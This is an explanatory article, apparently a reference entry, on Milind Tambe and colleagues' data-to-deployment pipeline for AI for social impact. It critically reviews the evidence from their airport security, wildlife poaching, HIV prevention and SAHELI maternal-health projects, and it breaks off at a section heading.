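# The Data-to-Deployment Pipeline: Milind Tambe and Colleagues' Framework for AI for Social Impact

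## What the 2020 article argues

The data-to-deployment pipeline is a method for artificial intelligence research that aims to help society directly. Researchers first spend time with the people who face a problem, then build a system to help them, and finally test it where those people would use it. The computer scientists Andrew Perrault, Fei Fang, Arunesh Sinha and Milind Tambe set out the method in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Impact*, an article in the winter 2020 issue of *AI Magazine* (volume 41, issue 4). They drew it from twelve years of projects in public security, wildlife conservation and public health, beginning in 2007 with a system that planned police patrols at Los Angeles airport.

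The article grew out of the Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award, which Tambe won in 2019 from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. The award recognized his work on multi-agent systems (settings in which several decision-makers affect one another) and its use on social problems. The winner gives a keynote lecture at a conference on applied AI and publishes a linked article in *AI Magazine*, subject to the magazine's approval. The four authors posted a preprint, *AI for Social Impact*, with nearly the same wording in December 2019. In keeping with this origin, the article draws lessons from the authors' own past projects. It does not compare projects that followed the method with projects that did something else.

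The method has four stages. During immersion, researchers gather the available data and learn, often on site, who makes which decisions, with what information and at what cost. They then build a predictive model to estimate what nobody can observe directly, such as where poachers will set snares. Next, they write a prescriptive algorithm that turns those estimates into a decision about where to send limited staff or equipment. Finally, they return to the site to field-test and deploy the system, comparing it with existing practice and revising the design if necessary.

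### What counts as AI for Social Impact

Perrault and colleagues treat AI for Social Impact as a subdiscipline of AI and give what they call a rough definition in three parts. First, the research must have measurable benefit to society as a first-class goal, whereas much AI work helps people only years later, once someone has refined it into a usable tool. Second, it mainly serves vulnerable groups, "the disadvantaged or the endangered", who lack the resources to commission it. Third, it addresses areas that have gained little from AI, because funding has tended to go where there is commercial or government interest. All three parts describe work that nobody would do without the aim of social impact.

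The group's own security projects fit this definition badly, because counter-terrorism did not lack government interest in the 2000s. Their users were the Los Angeles airport police, the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard. The US Department of Homeland Security supported the evaluation of the airport system that Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues published as *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010). Applied strictly, the definition would include the conservation and health projects but exclude the airport project, where the programme began.

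Perrault and colleagues describe the problem the three fields share as "optimizing limited intervention resources when interacting with other agents". An intervention resource is anything scarce that can change the outcome, such as a patrol, a health worker's visit or a place in a training session. At one point, for example, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres. The other agents are the people whose behaviour also affects the outcome. Some are opponents, such as an attacker who watches airport patrols to decide when to strike. Others are not, such as homeless young people who may or may not pass on what a friend has told them about preventing HIV.

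Because people react to interventions, a list of high-risk places is not yet a plan. If police always guard the most valuable terminal, an attacker can choose another one. Reactions also affect the data. Tuberculosis patients in Mumbai who missed doses often soon resumed treatment, most likely because a health worker had stepped in. A model trained on those records without information about the interventions would learn to treat missed doses as a good sign.

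The framing takes the budget as given, a limitation that Tambe and his colleagues do not discuss. Researchers in the immersion stage ask how many rangers there are, then use the rest of the method to work out how to use those rangers well. Whether the park should have ten times as many is a political question, and for some social problems that kind of question may be more important.

### The case for deployment

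Perrault and colleagues never lay out their case for deployment step by step, but one can collect it from different parts of the article:

1. Any model of a social problem simplifies reality.
2. So only a field test can confirm that a system does what its designers intended.
3. Researchers learn things in the field that they would not have learned in the laboratory, and these change the design.
4. When a system fails in the field, the failure can pose a new research problem.
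5. Researchers who want social impact should therefore carry a project through every step, from the first data to a working system in the field.

Two of the group's projects show what researchers can learn in the field. In a talk that the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society released as the podcast *AI for Social Good* (2022), Tambe recalled expecting to get poaching data from Uganda by sending a few emails from his office. The Ugandans kept telling him to come in person, and he got the data after he eventually flew to Kampala and visited two parks. In Los Angeles, his team wrote an algorithm to pick which homeless youths should train as "peer leaders" and spread information about HIV. Some of them never turned up because the police had arrested them or they had no bus fare, so the team had to plan for absences and choose new people each week.

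The best example of a failure that led to new research comes from the Los Angeles rail system. The group gave transit police schedules for catching fare evaders, but officers could not keep to them because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting. The researchers then built a different model that allows for interruptions. In a 21-day test in 2013, it led to significantly more evaders being caught than the existing approach did. Tambe has since made the general claim that social impact and innovation in AI go hand in hand, most recently in a lecture that AIhub reported in *#AAAI2024 invited talk* (2024). The rail project shows that they can, but it is hard to judge how often they do from projects that the group itself chose to write up.

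The claim that *only* a field test can confirm success is harder to defend, for reasons Tambe had helped to explain ten years earlier. Taylor and colleagues, including Tambe, asked how anyone could tell whether the airport system, ARMOR, was working. Much of its value lies in deterrence, and nobody can count attacks that did not happen. Switching the system on and off on different days would be "at best impractical and at worst unethical". They therefore looked at several kinds of evidence. In the mathematical model, three canine units on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on a uniformly random one. In laboratory games, paid volunteers played the attacker, and ARMOR's schedules again beat the random ones. Security experts approved of the system. The field record consisted mainly of arrests and seizures, such as seven stops in January 2009 that turned up firearms. The researchers called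 these data encouraging but "not conclusive".

The field evidence had another weakness. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint each day; afterwards, a larger security budget let them run several. Perrault and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are too rare to make evaluation easy, and they report that seizures of guns and drugs rose after the deployment, but they do not mention the extra checkpoints. Some of the rise may have been due to the larger budget.

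A more modest version of the claim holds up. A field comparison can show what no simulation can when outcomes are frequent and visible, as with snares, fare evaders or HIV tests, but when they are rare or invisible it is one source of evidence among several, and perhaps not the best. Tambe and his colleagues also did not apply their own standard to every project. Their figures for tuberculosis (21 per cent more high-risk patients identified, 76 per cent more missed doses caught) come from recorded data, and they describe no field trial of that system.

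### How far the claim reaches

Perrault and colleagues contrast deployment with "improvements in computational methodology". They say only that an academic approach that stresses better methods is "not necessarily well-suited" to getting a system into use soon. They do not mention benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use to compare systems, so citing them as critics of benchmarks in particular would be a mistake.

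They also do not want all AI research to work this way. They write that people who develop computational methods often have no need to think about the end product, because expanding knowledge is a sufficient aim, "and rightly so". On this view, a theorist who does no fieldwork is doing nothing wrong, but her work is not AI for Social Impact.

Tambe said more bluntly in the ARC Centre talk that concentrating only on better algorithms is no use, and that work that does not achieve social impact is not AI for Social Impact. Taken literally, this would exclude any well-run project that failed in the field, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new research problems come from such failures. The 2020 wording is better because it makes demonstrating impact a key *objective*.

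### Choosing projects that can deploy soon

The article ends with six lessons, the first of which includes a rule for choosing projects. Tambe and his colleagues select those "that can lead directly to real-world deployment in the near future". Even if only a field test can show that a system works, this does not justify preferring projects that can be deployed soon, because a project that reaches the field after fifteen years meets that condition as well as one that takes two. The preference needs a further premise, perhaps that help now matters more than help later, or that most long projects end before anyone tests them. Both premises are plausible, but Tambe and his colleagues do not argue for either.

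If applied strictly, the rule could work against the people in the definition. An organisation is ready for a deployment when it has records, staff, equipment and some stability, and the groups that AI has most neglected may have none of these. Strict use of the rule would also exclude problems whose results take years to appear and those that need a method nobody has invented yet.

It is also hard to predict which projects will succeed. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, report that collaborators willing to design and deploy a system are often hard to find, and that many projects stall at the proof of concept. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, point out that luck plays a part, and that a method can change practice even if its inventors never deploy it.

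The best argument for the rule is the state of the literature. Of the 112 papers on agentic AI for social good surveyed in *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), only five report a field deployment, and 79 are purely conceptual or rely on simulation alone. The survey fairly warns that premature deployment can do harm in high-stakes settings, but too little deployment is the more common fault, so a rule that leans too far towards deployment may do some good.

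Tambe's group has interpreted "the near future" broadly. It started its HIV work in Los Angeles in 2013, according to *Generative AI for Social Impact* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In 2020, Perrault and colleagues could report only small field tests, such as a pilot with communities of 60 youths. The results of a study with 750 youths came out in 2021.

### The other five lessons

The second lesson is that researchers should go out into the field, both for the reasons already given and to learn what computing power and internet connection the eventual users will have.

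The third concerns data and is the most detailed. Perrault and colleagues regard a shortage of data as normal in this kind of work and think researchers should plan for it from the start. They offer four strategies. One is to make data collection part of the deployment plan, since collecting data may itself energise the staff of a motivated partner organisation. Another is to treat the choice of what to collect as a research problem. In Los Angeles, mapping all the friendships among the youths at a centre took social workers many weeks, so the group wrote an algorithm that needs answers from only 18 per cent of them. In field tests it did as well as the version that needs the full map. Perrault and colleagues add that a solution will last only if the benefit of the data exceeds the cost of collecting them. A third strategy is to pick algorithms that suit sparse data, which can mean using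 older statistical methods instead of newer ones that learn from very large datasets. The fourth is for cases where data are too rare, expensive or sensitive to use, as with terrorist attacks, when researchers can turn to expert judgement or to experiments with volunteers.

In work published after the 2020 article, Kong and colleagues, including Tambe, still list scarce data as one of three obstacles to deployment. They propose to ease the shortage by training a generative model on real social networks and using it to produce artificial ones. By the 2020 article's reasoning, an artificial network is another simplification, so someone would have to check in the field that plans made with it work.

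In the fourth lesson, the authors ask their colleagues to evaluate AI for Social Impact differently from other AI research, because so much of the effort goes into partnerships, modelling and field studies. They do not say what the new criteria should be, though they cite a AAAI conference track that already makes some allowance for the extra work. They also note that a social work journal might publish a careful description of a problem and the people it affects, but an AI venue generally would not unless the paper also included a deployed intervention. As a result, a team can spend a long time on immersion and have nothing to publish.

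The fifth lesson is to build partnerships with researchers in other disciplines who know the social problem well. The authors say AI researchers see a problem in terms of AI methods and need partners who approach it differently. The advice is sound, but they do not explain how to find such partners or what to do when the two sides disagree.

The article discusses fairness last, in a single paragraph under the heading "an emerging concern". Tambe and his colleagues write that fairness had previously been part of the ethos of their partner organisations. Those partners were becoming more aware of bias in AI, and questions had begun to come up. The group was exploring algorithmic answers to some of them, and left for future work how such answers fit with what the people involved consider fair.

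An ethos gives little guidance once an algorithm allocates resources, and the article includes a case that needed more. For the tuberculosis patients, the group tried decision-focused learning, which means training a predictive model for the quality of the decisions it leads to. The group estimated that this increased the number of successful interventions by about 15 per cent. The model was more accurate about patients whom a health worker could help, but less accurate about patients overall. That may well be the right trade-off for a clinic with too few staff, but it leaves some sick people with worse predictions than they would otherwise have had. The group describes this trade-off only a page before discussing fairness, but does not connect the two.

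## How the four stages work

Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so an error at one stage passes on to the next. Most of the group's field tests check only one or two stages, so a good field result can leave the others unproven.

### Immersion

Researchers begin with the partner organisation's records and a list of questions. Perrault and colleagues ask who the agents are, meaning everyone whose decisions affect the outcome, and what information each has when deciding. They also ask what actions each agent can take, how those actions affect the other agents, what they cost and how large the budgets are.

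At Los Angeles airport, the agents were the police and a possible attacker. The police could cover only some of the terminals at once, and the attacker could watch them before choosing a target. Airport safety experts estimated how much harm a successful attack on each terminal would do, based ultimately on the number of lives at risk. The researchers also received detailed passenger figures for different times of day.

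Nobody could interview the attacker. When the group cannot get the information it needs, it makes a pessimistic assumption, in this case that the attacker knows how often the police guard each terminal but not where they will be on a given day. This is prudent, but the best plan against a well-informed attacker may not be the best one against a careless attacker.

Even people who answer honestly may leave things out. To plan HIV prevention among homeless youths in Los Angeles, the group needed to know who was friends with whom. In *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2018) compared the answers of 72 youths at a drop-in centre, which offers services such as food and case management, with researchers' observations and staff reports. The three sources together produced 112 friendships, of which the youths had named only 51. Their answers were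 still good enough for choosing peer leaders, since in simulations a plan based on them achieved at least 87 per cent of what was possible with the full list.

### Predictive model

The second stage uses the records from immersion to estimate what they leave out. In the Mumbai tuberculosis project, this meant predicting which patients would stop taking their medicine. The World Health Organization recommends that a health worker watch patients take their pills, but travelling to a clinic costs money and can expose a patient to stigma. Digital systems let patients confirm their doses remotely, for example with a toll-free call, and health workers use a dashboard to decide who needs attention.

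Training a model on such records to predict missed doses is risky because health workers' unrecorded interventions make missed doses look like a good sign. The model may still do well when researchers test it on other records from the same clinic, because unrecorded interventions shaped those too. But if health workers trust the model and stop contacting patients who miss doses, those patients will lose the contact their recovery depended on.

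The group corrected for this using its knowledge of the rules health workers follow when choosing whom to contact. The corrected model identified more high-risk patients and more missed doses than the rules of thumb then in use.

The group then tried decision-focused learning. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its predictions as accurate as possible across all patients. Decision-focused learning instead adjusts the model to improve the results of the clinic's decisions. During training, it works out whom the clinic would contact based on the predictions and scores the model by how well those choices turn out.

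A more accurate model can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a health worker has time for one visit, which would help patient A with probability 0.5 and patient B with probability 0.4. If a model estimates 0.44 for A and 0.46 for B, both estimates are close, but a health worker who relies on them will visit B. She would make the better choice, A, with a model that estimates 0.9 and 0.1, even though both of those numbers are far off. The Mumbai model likewise gave up some accuracy for better choices.

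All the Mumbai results come from existing data, so they support only the predictive stage. The estimated 15 per cent gain from decision-focused learning is the least secure result, because it depends on what would have happened if a health worker had contacted different patients, which records cannot show directly.

Wildlife records have a similar gap. The group's Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) divides a park into one-kilometre squares and predicts where poachers will be active, using features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. Rangers can walk past a snare without seeing it, so a square with no recorded snares may be safe or may have had too few patrols. An early version ignored this and was only partly successful on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A later version trained a separate model for each level of patrol effort and combined them,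 which improved accuracy.

### Prescriptive algorithm

The third stage takes the estimates, the budget and the practical constraints, and produces a plan. For the airport, the group used a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a randomised patrol plan and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks the best target. If cᵢ is the probability that a patrol covers target *i*, Perrault and colleagues define the value of an attack there to each side as follows:

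- Defender's expected utility = cᵢ × (defender's payoff if *i* is covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × (defender's payoff if *i* is uncovered)
- Attacker's expected utility = cᵢ × (attacker's payoff if *i* is covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × (attacker's payoff if *i* is uncovered)

The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected utility for him. The solution, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, is the set of probabilities that leaves the defender best off when the attacker chooses this way.

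Suppose one patrol guards two terminals. A successful attack gains the attacker 10 points at terminal A or 5 at terminal B, and the defender loses the same amount. If the attack is foiled, both get 0. If the patrol guards A with probability *c* and B the rest of the time, the attacker's expected gain is 10 × (1 − *c*) at A and 5 × *c* at B. Guarding A more often makes A less attractive and B more so, so the defender does best when the two expected gains are equal. That happens when 10 − 10*c* = 5*c*, or *c* = 2/3.

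| Patrol plan | Attacker's expected gain at A | Attacker's expected gain at B | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Guard each half the time | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Guard A two thirds of the time, B one third | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The best plan depends on both the loss estimates and the pessimistic assumption about the attacker. If a successful attack on B causes a loss of 8 instead of 5, the attacker will choose B under the two-thirds plan, and the expected loss rises to 5.33, which is higher than under an even split. If the attacker ignores the patrols and always attacks A, the best plan is to always guard A.

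People must also be able to carry out the plans. A ranger's patrol must start and end at the same post, cover a limited distance and avoid ground nobody can cross. PAWS looks for the routes on which rangers should find the most snares within those limits. A separate part of the system builds a kind of street map of the terrain. Perrault and colleagues credit this map with the success of a test in Malaysia, where rangers found several signs of human and animal activity.

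In the HIV project, the other agents were friends instead of opponents, so the group used a different model, in which each informed youth has some probability of passing the information to each friend. The group then looked for the few youths who would spread it furthest. Checking every option is impractical because there are about 14 billion ways to choose six people from 150. HEALER, the group's first algorithm used in the field, splits the problem into many smaller ones and combines the answers. It chooses a few peer leaders at a time so that social workers can report back before the next choice.

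HEALER needs the whole friendship network and an assumed probability that information will pass between friends, which nobody had data to estimate. Its successor, CHANGE, needs only a sample of the network. Social workers interview a random youth about his friends, then interview one of those friends, and repeat this until they have spoken to about a fifth of the group. Interviewing friends helps them reach popular youths, who appear on more lists of friends. In the group Wilder and colleagues studied, a youth had 2.98 friends on average, but a randomly chosen friend had 4.04. CHANGE also looks for peer leaders who would spread information reasonably well whatever the true probability is, and it runs in minutes on a laptop.

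### Field tests of security patrols

In the last stage, researchers take a working system back to the site and should compare it fairly with existing practice. This was hardly possible with ARMOR because attacks were rare and the security budget was growing. The police used the system for another ten years after their own internal evaluations, which suggests they found it practical but is not evidence that it prevented attacks.

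The US Coast Guard's experience with a related system called PROTECT is slightly better evidence. Coast Guard data showed that patrols became harder to predict, which confirms that the prescriptive algorithm worked as intended. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port, although it had added no patrols. The increase could mean that patrols were detecting a larger share of the illicit activity or that more of it was taking place.

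Fare evasion is common on the Los Angeles rail system, so the group could run a proper comparison there. Interruptions ruined its first schedules, a problem any transit officer could have explained during immersion. The new model, a Markov decision process, specifies an action for each situation officers might face, so an interrupted patrol can continue from wherever it is.

In the randomised 21-day comparison, the new patrols did better on all three measures: captures, warnings and violations per half-hour. This is good evidence for the prescriptive algorithm under working conditions, and the best the group has from its security projects. The comparison does not show that fewer people travelled without a ticket. Perrault and colleagues concede that fare evasion has limited social importance, but they chose it because incidents were frequent and the data were easy to get.

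### Field tests of poaching predictions

In the first test of PAWS, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park visited two rarely patrolled areas that the model rated as hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 per cent of earlier months. In a larger, eight-month test, rangers visited 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low risk. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. In *Taking It for a Test Drive*, Gholami and colleagues (2017) conclude that the model can predict where snaring will and will not occur.

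That conclusion is right, and it concerns the predictive stage. Comparing high-risk with low-risk areas shows whether the model ranks them correctly. To find out whether PAWS reduces poaching, the researchers would have to compare the number of snares set or animals killed in places that use it with the number in similar places that do not. Poachers might move once rangers start visiting their favourite spots, and comparing high-risk with low-risk areas could not have detected that.

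The later test in Cambodia has the same limit. From December 2018, rangers in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary patrolled areas that PAWS had rated as high, medium or low risk. According to *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), they found no poaching in the low-risk areas despite comparable effort, and the differences between risk groups were statistically significant (p = 0.023 and 0.007). In the first month they removed more than a thousand snares. Each snare could have killed an animal, so the patrols probably did some good, but there is no figure for how many rangers would have removed on their usual routes.

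By 2020 the developers were adding PAWS to SMART, a tool for recording patrols that more than 800 protected areas had adopted. This would make PAWS's predictions widely available, though the areas that had adopted SMART were not necessarily using them.

### Field tests of HIV prevention

The HIV project progressed furthest, from pilots with about 60 youths each to a trial with more than 700. Social workers already used peer leaders, usually choosing the youths with the most friends. The pilots and the trial tested whether an algorithm could choose better.

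Perrault and colleagues report that HEALER's peer leaders reached about 75 per cent of the other youths, compared with 25 per cent for peer leaders chosen for their popularity. Yadav, Wilder and colleagues (2018) give similar figures, about 70 and 27 per cent, in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization*. They plausibly attribute the gap to popular youths often being friends with each other. Friendships between two peer leaders, who had nothing new to tell each other, made up 21 per cent of all friendships in the popularity pilot and 8 per cent in HEALER's.

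The claim about HIV testing is weaker. The 2020 article says that 30 to 40 per cent of "the community" began testing under HEALER and nobody did under the popularity method. Yadav and colleagues' figure of 37 per cent covers only youths who were not peer leaders, had heard the message and had not had a recent test when the pilot began. That group must have been small, because only 48 of the pilot's 62 participants took part in the one-month follow-up, according to *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016). *Piloting the use of artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions* (Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports a smaller difference among participants in general after three months. Testing rose by 18.8 per cent with HEALER and by 8.1 per cent with the popularity method.

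CHANGE then had its own pilot with 64 youths, in which the peer leaders reached 80 per cent of the other youths who answered the follow-up survey. Wilder and colleagues do not claim that CHANGE is better than HEALER. The difference could be chance, and only about 55 per cent of the youths took part in the follow-up. In these pilots, each method was tried with a single group of youths, so differences between the groups could also explain some of the results.

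The larger trial ran from 2016 to 2018 at three drop-in centres. Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth*, describe three arms: 253 youths in groups where CHANGE chose the peer leaders, 209 in groups where the most popular youths were the peer leaders, and 251 in groups with no peer leaders. Each centre hosted every arm once, six months apart, so that new youths could arrive in between. The researchers could not randomise individuals because friends in different arms would have talked to each other. In the first two arms, a fifth of the youths received four hours of training as peer leaders, followed by seven weeks of short check-ins.

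The table gives the percentages at the start, after one month and after three months, among those who answered.

| Outcome | CHANGE | Popularity | No peer leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom, past month | 27 → 18 → 18 | 33 → 35 → 24 | 22 → 21 → 24 |
| Vaginal sex without a condom, past month | 36 → 30 → 20 | 42 → 43 → 32 | 46 → 35 → 40 |
| HIV test, past six months | 74 → 82 → 75 | 67 → 80 → 74 | 72 → 81 → 83 |
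| Correct answers in an HIV quiz | 58 → 69 → 65 | 56 → 64 → 63 | 57 → 63 → 59 |

Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth*, stress that key risk behaviours fell significantly in the CHANGE arm and not in the others. That does not show that CHANGE works better than popularity, because a significant change in one arm and a non-significant change in another may not differ significantly. Rice and colleagues compared the two directly and found that, after one month, anal sex without a condom had fallen significantly more with CHANGE (odds ratio 0.43, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.97). By three months, however, the raw figures had fallen by nine percentage points in both arms.

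So the main advantage over selecting by popularity was speed. Rice and colleagues argue that speed matters because many youths leave a centre within three months and earlier protection means fewer infections. I think they are right, but this is a smaller benefit than the pilots suggested. The evidence for it also relies on youths' own reports of their behaviour, and about 42 per cent of them had dropped out of the survey by the third month.

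HIV testing, the most striking result of the pilots, rose in all three arms after a month and did not improve more with peer leaders than without them. Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that simply asking youths about testing may have prompted some to get a test, which was easy to do at the centres. Such questions could also have increased testing in the pilots.

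Unlike the PAWS comparisons, this trial tested the whole chain, from the friendship data to people's behaviour, but it leaves some doubt about how the chain worked. CHANGE chooses peer leaders to spread information, but the clear gains in HIV knowledge were among the peer leaders. Perhaps the others picked up a habit from their friends without learning the facts in the quiz, or perhaps the arms differed in some way that the researchers did not measure.

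## SAHELI: one project from first data to daily use

SAHELI is a system that chooses which mothers a charity's health workers should call each week. Tambe and his colleagues built it with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health information to pregnant women and new mothers by phone. The name means "female friend" in Hindi. The project ran from spring 2020 to summer 2025, as Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decisions and Deployment*, and it went through all four stages of the pipeline. The team calls its field visits "immersion" but does not divide the rest of its work into the 2020 article's stages, so the division below is this reference's own.

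### Immersion

ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends women one- or two-minute recorded messages, timed to their stage of pregnancy or the age of their baby. About 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and about 22 per cent drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can fix a practical problem, such as messages that arrive at a bad time, or encourage a woman to keep listening, but ARMMAN has too few health workers to call everyone.

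The researchers first tried to predict who would stop listening. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used the call records of 329,489 women who had registered in 2018. Their chosen model used each woman's registration details and first month of calls, and identified 74 per cent of those who would later listen to few messages. A rule that assumed each woman would carry on as she had in her first month identified 70 per cent.

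A pilot that began in October 2020 tested whether contacting such women helped. It involved 6,563 women who the model predicted would listen little. Of the women health workers called, 37.6 per cent went on to listen well, compared with 27.7 per cent of those who got a text message and 23.3 per cent of those nobody contacted.

Calls worked, but ARMMAN could not call everyone the model flagged, and a high risk of dropping out does not mean that a call will help. This early field work led Nishtala and colleagues to conclude that they needed to estimate the effect of a call, not just predict who would drop out, and to keep updating that estimate because many women stop listening and start again.

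Talking to health workers changed the details too. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team learned network outages had distorted the listening records, so they removed the affected groups from the training data. They also learned that a second call soon after the first did less good, so they lengthened the minimum gap between calls from three weeks to twelve.

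### Predictive model

The team framed the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit, a model for choosing which few of many cases to act on at each step. "Restless" means that the cases change even when nobody acts on them. Each case is a mother, who counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Health workers can call at most K mothers each week, and the aim is to have as many mothers engaged as possible over the long run.

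Four transition probabilities describe each mother. They are her chances of being engaged next week if she is:

- engaged now and gets a call
- engaged now and gets no call
- not engaged now and gets a call
- not engaged now and gets no call

A new mother has no listening history, so the team had to predict these numbers from her registration data, such as age, education, income and who owns the phone. Few earlier mothers had received calls, which made the effect of a call especially hard to estimate. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues therefore sorted 4,238 earlier mothers into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls. They pooled the data within each cluster, then trained a model to assign new mothers to clusters from their registration data.

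The version that ARMMAN later deployed had 20 clusters and predicted the two no-call probabilities only roughly, with an average error of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this error is probably noise in the "true" values, since each comes from one woman's limited record. The team passed over a slightly more accurate alternative, with an error of 0.37, because it put too many women in the same few clusters, and women in the same cluster and state get the same priority.

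The model also assumes that only a mother's current state matters, so it treats one who has ignored every message for two months the same as one who missed only last week's. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024), which describes a later system for another ARMMAN programme, lists this assumption and the need for detailed registration data among SAHELI's limitations.

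### Prescriptive algorithm

Finding the best plan for all the mothers together is impractical, because N mothers can be in 2ᴺ combinations of states. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that scores each case separately. Imagine that someone pays the planner a subsidy, λ, for every week in which a mother gets no call. As the subsidy rises, leaving her alone becomes more attractive. The Whittle index is the smallest subsidy that makes the two options equally good:

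W(s) = inf { λ : Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call) }

Here *s* is the mother's current state, and Q_λ is the expected long-run value of an action when the subsidy is λ. A high index means it would take a large subsidy to make skipping the call as valuable as making it. Each week SAHELI ranks the mothers by their index, and health workers call the top K.

The mother most likely to drop out may not be the one to call. Suppose that two mothers are not engaged now:

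| | Chance of engagement without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mother B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Without a call, A is more likely than B to stay away. But calling 100 mothers like A would bring back about five more of them next week, compared with about 30 for 100 mothers like B.

This one-week comparison simplifies the Whittle index. If only next week counted, the index would equal the gain in the last column. The real index also includes later weeks, which can reverse the order. If bringing A back led to ten extra weeks of listening and bringing B back led to only one, a call to A would add 0.5 weeks of listening on average and a call to B would add 0.3.

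In *Making every call count*, a public account of the project, Tambe and Taneja write that the model identified the participants "most at risk of disengaging". That describes the team's first approach better than it describes SAHELI, under which mothers like A may never get a call because they are hard to persuade. SAHELI did, however, favour poorer and less educated women, as ARMMAN wanted. Women with little or no schooling made up 2.8 per cent of those enrolled but 5.5 per cent of those SAHELI selected.

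### Field tests of listening

The first trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women and lasted seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided the women into three groups. In one, health workers called the women with the highest Whittle indices. In another, they made the same number of calls in rotation, starting with the women who had enrolled earliest. Women in the third group got no calls from ARMMAN unless they asked for one. The health workers did not know which group a woman was in.

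Engagement drops were 32 per cent lower than with no calls (p = 0.044) and 28.3 per cent lower than with rotation (p = 0.098). Rotation reduced them by only 5.2 per cent compared with no calls (p = 0.74).

Only the comparison with rotation measures the value of choosing whom to call, since both groups got the same number of calls. Mate and colleagues describe its result as significant, but the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rotation was also a weak baseline. In the first week, 36 per cent of its calls went to women who were already listening, while none of the calls based on the Whittle index did. Health workers could have avoided calling women who were already listening by using a simple list of who had missed the previous week's messages. The trial did not test this method, so it is unclear how much the bandit would improve on it.

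A later trial divided 9,000 women equally into three groups to compare two ways of training the model with making no calls. Decision-focused learning trained the model with listening as the goal, while the ordinary two-stage method trained it to predict the four probabilities accurately and then computed the indices. After six weeks of calls, decision-focused learning had cut engagement drops by 31 per cent compared with no calls, and the two-stage method had cut them by 10 per cent.

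An engagement drop is one woman-week of lost listening, so a woman who stops for five weeks adds five. Dividing the drops prevented by the number of calls gives a rough way to compare the trials:

| Trial and method | Women in group | Calls per week | Drops prevented | Drops prevented per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rotation | 7,668 | about 225 | 101 | 0.06 |
| 2021, restless bandit | 7,668 | about 225 | 622 | 0.39 |
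| Later trial, two-stage | 3,000 | 300 | 181 | 0.10 |
| Later trial, decision-focused | 3,000 | 300 | 560 | 0.31 |

The 2021 system also used a two-stage method, yet it prevented almost four times as many drops per call as the two-stage method in the later trial. One likely reason is diminishing returns, since the later trial had enough calls for 60 per cent of each group, compared with about 20 per cent in 2021, and health workers had to go further down the list. Decision-focused learning clearly did better than the two-stage method in the later trial, although Verma and colleagues give no p-value for the difference in their summary. The two trials together do not show that decision-focused learning improved on the 2021 system.

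### Deployment

ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022. Health workers register women at hospitals or on their doorsteps, and the women then start to receive messages. At the start of each week, SAHELI lists the women to call, and a phone app divides the names among the health workers, who try each number up to three times. By 2023 the health workers could make 1,000 calls a week, while about 20,000 women were enrolling each month.

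The system had to be cheap to run. With 20 clusters and two states there are only 40 possible indices, so the team could compute them in advance and look them up each week. To keep the system working, the team also came to rely on ARMMAN's staff to spot output that looked wrong. On one occasion the results were poor because the format of the charity's data had changed.

In their 2023 paper, Verma and colleagues compared 5,000 women under SAHELI with a similar group who got no calls. Over three months, the SAHELI group had 30.5 per cent fewer engagement drops. They also report a 46.4 per cent gain in "content exposure", measured relative to the decline in listening in the other group. The absolute gain was about 12 seconds per woman. That average includes women in the SAHELI group who were not called, and the quarter who had listened least beforehand gained 39 seconds. Even so, these are small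 amounts of health information.

The team also asked women about calls they had received a year earlier. Of the 134 who remembered the details, half said they listened more regularly because the call had taught them more about mMitra. About a fifth mentioned a practical fix, such as a corrected delivery date or a better time slot.

SAHELI's developers say it had benefited over 350,000 mothers by the end of the project. They had expected to reach one million by the end of 2023. The 350,000 presumably includes every mother SAHELI considered for a call, since at 1,000 calls a week health workers would have made only about 170,000 calls by summer 2025, too few to reach them all.

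### From listening to health behaviour

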